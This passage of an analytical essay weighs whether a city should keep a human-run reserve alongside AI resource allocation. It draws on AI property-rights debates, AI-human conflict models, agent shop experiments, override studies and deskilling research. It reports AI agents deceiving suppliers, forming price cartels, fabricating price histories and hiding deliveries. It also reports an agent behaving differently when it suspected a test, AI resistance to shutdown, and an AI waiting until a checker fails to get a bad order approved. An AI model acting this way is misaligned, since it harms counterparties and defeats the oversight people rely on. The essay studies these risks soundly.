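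Barnett himself wants AI systems to gain freedoms gradually, because we have long experience of how children turn out and none of how advanced AI will. One of his critics would withhold rights until AI systems reliably share human aims. Another commenter replies that nobody would require this of the next generation of people. Much of this dispute is about timing, which is a reason to prefer a reserve that the city reviews every ten years over a permanent one. The council can hand over more later, but it may be unable to take anything back from a very capable AI. If the AI systems have interests, though, waiting can also wrong them, because the city can't compensate a system it has deleted in the meantime.

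### Peace through property

Salib and Goldstein put moral status aside and argue that giving AI systems property rights would make people safer. They consider systems that are about as capable as people, plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. By law, such a system belongs to a company, which has a strong incentive to switch it off and replace it with one that serves the company better, so the system has a reason to resist.

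One model is a game with two players, people and AI. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The model's numbers are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking is worth 1,000 and holding back nothing. If the other side holds back, attacking is worth 5,000 and holding back 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

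A law against deleting AI systems might solve the problem, but the solution would be fragile. Suppose people still make an obedient AI work for them, but the law forces them to treat it better, so that people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. The AI also has reason to expect people to repeal the law, because only they lose by it.

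Both sides gain from trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people trade computing power to an AI for a vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best to take what the other offers and give nothing back. If courts enforce the contract, keeping it is worth 3 to each side and breaking it only 2. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach, but they can enforce thousands of small deals. After 1,667 of them, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

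Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less, and claim that including it would generally just require more deals. This is true only for very patient players. If each deal counts for a fraction r less than the one before, all future deals together are worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. That limit equals a discount of about 20% a year if deals happen daily, but only 0.7% a year if they happen monthly. If an AI thought people would have nothing left to sell after three years of daily deals, it would expect to earn about 3,300 from trade and would do better to attack.

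The argument depends heavily on how long people stay useful. Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful even after AI systems do every job better. They compare the AI to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity than of time. If chips are scarce, it could pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. But if energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do best to take all the power, which would make the city's 20-megawatt plant an obvious target.

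Salib and Goldstein have some evidence that trade prevents violence, though all of it concerns people. In a review they cite, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Salib and Goldstein also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent for their money, even though this damaged Portugal's own trade. They conclude that owners need legal protection from violence in addition to property. The case also shows that a state may destroy people whose business benefits it.

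Barnett's critics add that an AI allowed to own property could still gain by breaking other rules. One imagines an AI that would double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40% chance of being caught. Barnett replies that people also have conflicting aims but mostly live peacefully because they gain little from crime. The critic thinks people behave well largely because they want to fit in, a desire AI systems may not share.

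None of this is an argument against the council's tenth. If people owned nothing, they would have little to trade and little to fight with. Salib and Goldstein even suggest that people should prepare ways to make an attack expensive, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. They illustrate the cost of war with a conflict that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. The same calculation for other odds shows how large a human share an AI would have reason to tolerate:

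| AI's chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | Human share that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | about 1% to 21% |
| 99% | 2% | about 1% to 3% |

Gains from trade would widen these ranges. Without those gains, a human share of a tenth is safe from an AI that is almost sure to win a war as long as war remains destructive, but not if the AI can win with few losses. Barnett's critic similarly argues that as AI systems stand to lose less from war, the deals they offer people turn into extortion.

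Patel expects AI systems that work within human law to outcompete those that don't, because people start out owning the computers, factories and power contracts. He argues that light taxes and secure contracts would give AI systems a reason to stay, and cites the American government's success in governing Apple. A critic replies that the Apple example is weak evidence about a time when governments no longer depend on people's work. The critic also suggests that AI systems could weaken human claims legally, for example by challenging in court the taxes that support people. If AI systems had the right to sue, the yearly transfer into the city's reserve could be one of the first things they challenged.

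In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would respect human property to keep their own secure. He cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute members of his own congregation. The example also shows the argument's weakness, because Niemöller's famous poem is about people who did not speak up for others in time.

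Supporters of AI property rights disagree about when to grant them. Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, that property rights make no sense for a model such as Claude 4.5 Opus, and that an AI should first have desires that persist across contexts. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, but they would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves, or keep their activities secret. Their argument for granting rights early assumes that war is almost certain without them. They acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible, and in some of those peace could hold without any change in the law.

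### Who holds the reserve

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, retells a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the American government. He suggests that the yogurt stands for the people who will control AI, rather than for AI itself, and asks who will control them. He explores an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which a small elite no longer needs other people as workers or soldiers and so has no reason to pay for their schools or a basic income. AI companies could also punish a whole country by cutting off software it depends on.

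A human reserve could give a few people coercive power over a city. Suppose a city council keeps a 20-megawatt plant under human control, enough to meet a tenth of the city's usual electricity needs. If the AI-run grid fails, that plant is the only source of electricity left, and whoever controls it decides which districts get power. If the mayor alone controls it, and there is a 2% chance each year that she or a successor uses it to coerce residents, the council has accepted that risk to insure against a 1% chance of AI failure. Enlarging the reserve would increase the incentive to abuse it.

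The council can reduce this danger by dividing control. Suppose each possible keyholder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. With a single keyholder, there is a 10% chance that a corrupt person controls the plant and a 10% chance that it stays off in an emergency. If any three of five keyholders can start the plant, both chances fall to just under 1%. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but the plant would stay off in 41% of emergencies because at least one keyholder was unreachable. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If the mayor appoints all five, they may be no safer than the mayor alone.

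Keyholders must also be accountable, so the city would need a public record of each use and a court or an election that could remove them. The crew is another safeguard, because it can refuse an order to cut off a district for how it voted. An AI-run reserve that obeyed anyone with the password would lack this safeguard, which is a reason to prefer human operation apart from reliability. Citizen funds can spread ownership among many people, but they still need keyholders.

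Full delegation doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still sets the AI systems' goals and can change them. Carvalho worries mainly about those people. If a few companies or officials control the allocator, residents need a reserve more, provided the same people don't also control the reserve.

### Lives, living standards and self-government

In an invented example, a city keeps 200 million euros in a reserve that earns nothing. In a year when AI-managed assets grow by 10%, the city gives up 20 million euros. If its hospitals could save one more life for every 500,000 euros, that money would save 40 lives a year. If the AI systems have a 1% chance of failing each year, the reserve must save more than 4,000 lives in a failure to save more lives on average than the hospitals would. A reserve that would save 3,000 lives in a failure saves an average of 30 a year, 10 fewer than the hospitals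 would.

A resident who cares only about the number of lives saved should then vote against the motion. This argument gets stronger as AI systems get better at allocating resources, because doubling their advantage would double the number of lives lost. The patients who would die may also not value human control at all.

Other residents may think self-government is worth keeping even when someone else would govern better. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition hold that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. In the example, keeping self-government means ten more people die each year. Cities already make this sort of trade-off when they spend money on elections that could go to hospitals.

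An advocate of full delegation can answer that residents would still govern themselves if they voted on the AI systems' goals. Someone who agrees with Pettit would find this insufficient, because the residents would depend on the systems continuing to obey. They disagree about whether freedom requires only that others follow your instructions, or also that you could manage without them.

Self-government also calls for a different kind of reserve than insurance does. A power plant that stands idle until the grid fails protects residents but gives them little to govern. Residents who want to govern themselves should prefer a budget they spend by vote every year, even if they spend some of it badly. They also have a reason to reject any delegation that later residents could not undo, since those residents would have to live with a decision they had no vote on. The council could accept both points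 and still not know whether to keep 5% or 20%.

People who value self-government for its own sake will also find Barnett's argument harder to dismiss. If they think human self-government is worth losing lives for, they need a reason to deny self-government to AI systems with minds like ours.

A survey could estimate how much residents value self-government by asking how much richer they would have to be to give up control, though they might answer differently if a relative were among the patients. Moral argument can help them decide whether keeping control is worth ten deaths a year. Whether keeping it would lead to ten deaths or ten thousand depends on how much better the AI systems allocate resources, and on what people do with the control they keep.

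## Experiments: AI agents with budgets and people who can override them

Researchers have tested both how well AI systems allocate resources and what people do with the control they keep. In some experiments, an AI agent receives money or stock, and the researchers measure how much it has at the end. In others, people can correct an algorithm's decisions, and the researchers compare the results with those of the algorithm alone. Most of the budgets are about the size of a small shop's, so failures lose little money and are easy to follow.

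### A fridge in an office

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests AI agents by letting them run shops. Its founders began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Each task was easy, but every model went wrong in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when an agent ran out of room for its records, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

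In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop, a small fridge in Anthropic's office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products and set the prices. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss. One night, after a dispute about a conversation it had invented, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out exactly what had triggered this episode.

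The discounts matter more for a city that relies on correcting its AI systems, because a council that vetoed a bad decision by a system like Claudius would have to keep vetoing it. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius improved in the second phase. The agent ran on newer models, could always see what its stock had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but it changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

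Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, to stop it giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

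The council would run the same risk if it bought a second AI system to check the first. The section on decision theory assumed that half of the main system's failures would also disable an AI-run reserve. A single office shop isn't enough evidence for a better estimate, but its two agents did make the same mistake. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to sign. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

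Staff also stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. They took back control when it announced, based on a rigged vote, that one of their colleagues was now the chief executive. People could step in easily because Claudius could not pay for anything without them, and because many colleagues were watching one small shop for fun. City officials with 60,000 allocation decisions to check each day would catch far less.

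Even with a person in the payment chain, an agent can lose everything if customers try to exploit it. Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar pair of agents in their newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

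### Higher profits and more deception

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the simulation. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. If even one run had ended with no money, that margin would have been more than three times as wide. The collapses of early 2025 had therefore evidently stopped, at least for the best model in this test.

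The agents' honesty did not improve in the same way, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and press reports on the earlier models show.

| Model | Average balance after a year | What it did to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | Fixed prices with rivals and steered them to expensive suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented cheaper offers when bargaining and ignored customers who were owed refunds |
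| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate deliveries from suppliers as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

Some of this behaviour appears when several agents run machines side by side. In a July 2026 test described by the Russian edition of Inc., GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the purchase price was $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers had been sharing sales equally, one that took all the sales by charging a cent less would have nearly tripled its profit. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the cut the next day. Sol then asked the supposed management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement. Opus proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs and broke 11 agreements,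 while Sol broke two and a third model, Kimi K3, broke one.

This matters for the proposal to hire several AI suppliers instead of keeping a crew. If the suppliers' agents fix prices together, separate contracts protect the buyer less than they appear to. But the agents in this test betrayed each other so quickly that the buyer might still have gotten a good deal.

Andon Labs' results also vary by model. In May 2026, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported less price fixing and no deception, along with lower earnings. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to lying in negotiations, and that model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other simulations. The three models reported on in September deceived suppliers but did not collude. One of them, Opus 5.5, earned less than its predecessor despite being dishonest, so lying does not guarantee higher earnings. A council that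 replaced its AI system with a newer version would have to check the new version's conduct each time.

Defenders of the models can say that the agents were playing a game. They knew it was a simulation and had been told to end with as much money as possible. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models can. He is right that the excuse needs evidence, but the tests don't provide evidence against it either. Five or six runs per model are also too few to estimate reliably how often agents behave this way.

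An agent can also do badly because it suspects it is being tested. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* relayed Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recalled details of the simulation from the published paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the designers had planned for bankruptcies and refund claims. In a city, the same habit could lead an AI system to treat a real flood as a test.

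### Agents against a formula

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with a fixed program at running a network of 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse. It gave the models 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days and based demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. Orders took about three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan. The fixed program applied standard inventory formulas to the last 30 days' sales, weighed the cost of running out against the cost of waste, and restocked the machines weekly.

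The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs, averaging 309,000 yuan. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program.

Some of the mistakes were basic. Kimi K3 once tried to make 49 deliveries from a warehouse that lacked the products, and all 49 failed. In another run it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some of them weren't selling. The last order included 80 units of one such product, when the warehouse already had 2,158. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of all machine-days.

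The agents noticed some errors but didn't learn from them. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four deliveries of four units each when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake immediately, then made the same four requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues warn that conditions changed during the runs, so slower growth doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

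These results affect a − b, the yearly return the council gives up on each euro in the reserve. The program gained 171,000 yuan and the best agent gained 269,000. A human reserve that used such a program would have given up a little over a third of the best agent's gain on the same stock, but earned more than the other four agents.

The gap may already be larger elsewhere, and it will probably grow as models improve. All the runs also used one simulated world, with assumed reactions to price changes. The formula does well because next month's demand is usually similar to last month's. In an emergency, it would keep ordering based on past demand even though demand had changed, so a reserve that relied on it would still need people who could switch it off and make the decisions themselves.

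### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a credit card, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales from its seven real vending machines at a little over $14,000, less than two months of Luna's rent.

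Luna expected to make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An early Bloomberg report, summarised by a Ukrainian outlet, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, and it changed the staffing after talking to the team. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the relevant policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. The shop was still losing money in September, although the staff were satisfied, according to t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026).

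The shop's losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability, because many new shops lose money in their first months and Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison. Luna's memory lapse is stronger evidence, because Claudius and GLM-5.3-Flash also lost track of something they had already settled. Luna's mistakes harmed its staff less than they might have, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and its people sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

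### People who correct an algorithm

The best-known studies of human overrides predate today's agents and concern much simpler algorithms. At a car parts retailer, merchants could overrule a data-driven tool when they thought they knew better. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

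Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones, so the average combines two opposite effects. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while merchants may have heard about the product from suppliers and mechanics. For an old product, the data already contain most of what a merchant knows. Hayek's argument about local knowledge therefore holds here only for some products.

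In that case the company doesn't need overrides to use what its merchants know. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests letting buyers choose the products and leaving the algorithm to divide the stock among the shops. The council could do something similar by telling its AI systems what the residents need and leaving the daily schedule to them. This would improve the AI's decisions, but people would have no resources of their own to use if the systems failed.

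Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied overrides at Zalando, a large European online retailer where algorithms price most products and managers can change those prices. In two field experiments, they found that some interventions helped the company and others hurt it. The value of the power to override evidently depends on who holds it and which decisions it covers.

People often want this power even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they paid participants to forecast students' scores in a mathematics test and let them choose between a statistical model and their own judgment. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared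 with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast better, because more of them relied on the model.

In another experiment, participants found permission to adjust forecasts by 2 points about as attractive as permission to adjust them by 10. They seemed to want some control but not to mind much how little they had. If residents feel the same way, a small human reserve might make them more willing to delegate the rest. But they might also be content with a reserve far too small to keep the hospitals running, so their satisfaction would be a poor guide to how large it should be.

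*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the broadest summary of the older research. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

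Adding the AI improved results where people alone outperformed it, but adding people made results worse where the AI alone was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of gains. Allocating a budget mostly involves making decisions, and the council's AI systems are by assumption better than its officials. On this evidence, officials who adjust the AI's daily allocations will probably make them worse. In terms of the off-switch game, their error rate would be too high for asking them to improve the outcome.

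The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's agents, which can plan over longer periods and make different mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, people overrode AI agents in Project Vend and at Luna's shop, and this sometimes helped because they knew things such as the law on onions or could see that the shop was short of staff. But the companies chose to publish these cases, or journalists thought them worth reporting. Nobody counted how often a person talked Claudius, Project Vend's agent, out of a sensible decision, and customers certainly persuaded it to make many bad ones.

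### Routine corrections and rare failures

The merchants were adjusting a tool that worked normally, but the council wants its reserve for when the AI systems fail, so these findings don't show that people should never intervene. Someone who is worse than an algorithm at choosing between £14 and £15 may still be much better at seeing that £0.01 is wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that pricing software once offered thousands of products at a penny each and cost small sellers up to £100,000. Other programs, each tracking its competitors' prices, pushed the price of a textbook to $23 million.

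Like a reserve, a right to override can be worth its yearly cost if it occasionally prevents a disaster. Suppose the right costs 5.77% of profit in every normal year, as it did at the car-parts retailer, and the algorithm has a 1% chance each year of a failure that only an override could stop. The right pays for itself on average if such a failure would cost more than 5.77 years' profit. If people caught only half of the failures, the threshold would double to about 11.5 years' profit. A seller who feared ruin would keep the right even if it cost somewhat more than it saved on average.

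The retailer could instead forbid small price changes but still let staff stop a sale when a price falls by 90% overnight. This would catch the penny prices and avoid much of the routine loss. But it would have missed the onion contract, where the price looked ordinary and the problem was a law that neither agent had considered.

A human reserve separates the two powers differently. People leave the AI's nine tenths alone and run the remaining tenth themselves, so their everyday mistakes affect only that tenth. If they earned 5.77% less on it than the AI would, the loss would be about 0.6% of total profit. The real loss would probably be larger, because the merchants started from the tool's proposals, while people working without the AI would have to come up with their own. If the reserve sat idle, the loss would be 10% of total profit, more than the merchants' overrides cost on the whole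 business. Letting people use the reserve every day is therefore cheaper than leaving it idle, unless they lose money on it.

Short experiments can't measure how much protection the council would get in return. If an AI system has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, five simulated years of Vending-Bench 2 have only a 5% chance of including one. It would take about 300 years of operation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Researchers can reach 300 years by running many copies of a simulation, but the copies will contain only the kinds of trouble that the designers thought of. For example, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had gone out of business in Vending-Bench 2, a mistake it could make only because the designers had included suppliers that go bankrupt.

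Researchers could get closer by planting failures. They could let an agent run a network like the one in *AutoVend*, disable it without warning on day 100, and compare a human crew with a second AI system, each holding a tenth of the stock. In some runs the agent could keep working but start to pursue the wrong goal, to test whether the crew notices. One team would have to design the failures and another the defences, so that neither the crew nor the second system could prepare for a known list. Fable 5.2's suspicions show how hard it would be to keep the exercise secret from the AI. The crew would also need to have left the work to the agent for a long time, because people tested in their first week haven't had time to forget how to do it.

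## Skill studies: whether people can still use what they hold

If the city's AI systems run well for ten years, the crew of the 20-megawatt plant could forget how to run it in that time. The council would still own the plant and have fuel for it, but that would not help much in an emergency if the crew could no longer run it. If lack of practice raised the crew's failure rate from the 15% assumed in the section on decision theory to 50%, the human reserve would protect the city no better than the AI-run one, and it would still earn less.

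### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators therefore get the rare, difficult cases but lose the easy daily work that kept them in practice.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer make the adjustments, the experienced operator may overshoot like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so only when something has already gone wrong.

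Knowledge fades in the same way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The city's first crew would be people who ran the grid before the AI did, so the worst loss might come only when they retire.

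Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A crew that arrives at an idle plant during an emergency lacks this knowledge, which is another reason to use a reserve every day. Paying people to watch the AI instead would not work well, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

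Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Some operators look for practice on their own. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Pilots and doctors

Researchers have had decades to study whether autopilots erode pilots' skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study does not prove that practice caused the better flying, because the researchers did not decide who practised, and pilots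 who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation kept their skill at handling the controls better than their skill at the thinking that manual flight requires. If power plants are similar, the city's crew will be more likely to forget how to work out which valve to turn than how to turn it.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months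 after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have looked less carefully once they were used to having help. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but these growths were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

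The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Patients after the change were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detection 31% lower, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, other changes in the patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

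A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
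|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. Their design is stronger than the Polish one because they planned it in advance and compared each doctor's results after the tool was removed with that doctor's own earlier results. However, it also lacked a control group, and the uncertainty is large. The data for the experienced doctors do not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as big as the Polish fall. The tool also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later results for trainees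 who had learned with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies. A power-plant crew that hands everything to an AI for ten years would lose far more practice, and none of these studies measured anything like that. Gan and Gan propose a better test, in which researchers give teams an AI checker in random order and later take it away to see what each team can still do. Repeating the test over several years would show the council how quickly its crew's skill is likely to decline.

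### How much skill is enough

Gan and Gan also offer a way to calculate how much skill an organisation must hold before a failure. They consider people who check work for one kind of error, usually with the help of an automated checker. In the city, these could be engineers who look for dangerous switching orders in the grid's maintenance plan. If the checker stops working, the engineers must do all the checking themselves until newly trained colleagues can help.

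The calculation starts with a detection target, the share of errors the engineers must catch unaided, and a limit on false alarms, the share of good orders they wrongly reject. Together these determine the capability required:

K* = [z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(detection target)]² − baseline.

Here z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x, and the baseline is what people can do without special training. If other evidence remains after the checker fails, the required capability is lower.

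Suppose the engineers must catch half of the dangerous orders and may reject 5% of the good ones. Then z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.5) is 0. With Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25, K* is 1.645² − 0.25, or about 2.46.

Skill also decays while the engineers wait for help. If a fraction q of it survives each period, and new training takes L periods to have an effect, they must start with

K ≥ K* / q^(L − 1).

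In Gan and Gan's example, 90% of skill remains after each period and training takes four periods, so the starting level must be 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the required level. For the engineers, that starting level is about 3.37. The table shows the share of errors they would catch from each starting level.

| Period after the checker fails | Starting at 2.46 | Starting at 3.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
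| 2 | 47% | 57% |
| 3 | 44% | 53% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |

A team that barely meets the target on the first day therefore misses it from the second period on, even with a promise to retrain afterwards. A 90% target would require 8.31 at every point and about 11.4 at the start. The engineers would need less if checking by hand during the failure kept them in practice, or if trainees were already on their way.

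The model also explains why an organisation might let its staff's skills decline. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that know skill decays and bear all the losses from missed errors. With a weak checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice and catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a very good checker, it keeps no routine practice and catches 99.3% while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it fails. The better checker makes people's skill less valuable in normal times, so the organisation maintains less of it. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap between the two cases has shrunk to about six points.

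Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. A council that wants the lowest average cost may therefore be right to let its engineers' skills decline, but one that gives disasters more weight than they have in that average must set a separate minimum for skill. In the simulation, requiring the organisation with the best checker to be able to catch half of all errors at any time raises its costs by about 15%.

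Simpler measures can replace some of the skill. If the engineers reject 20% of good orders instead of 5% during a failure, the share of bad orders they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training. The council could also postpone maintenance or keep a second, independent checker.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the model can't be used to calculate how much training a real city should buy. It also covers only errors specified in advance. An AI system trying to get a bad order approved could wait until the checker fails, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors. A permanent minimum would protect against this tactic, but not against a type of error that nobody had listed.

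### A reserve of skilled people

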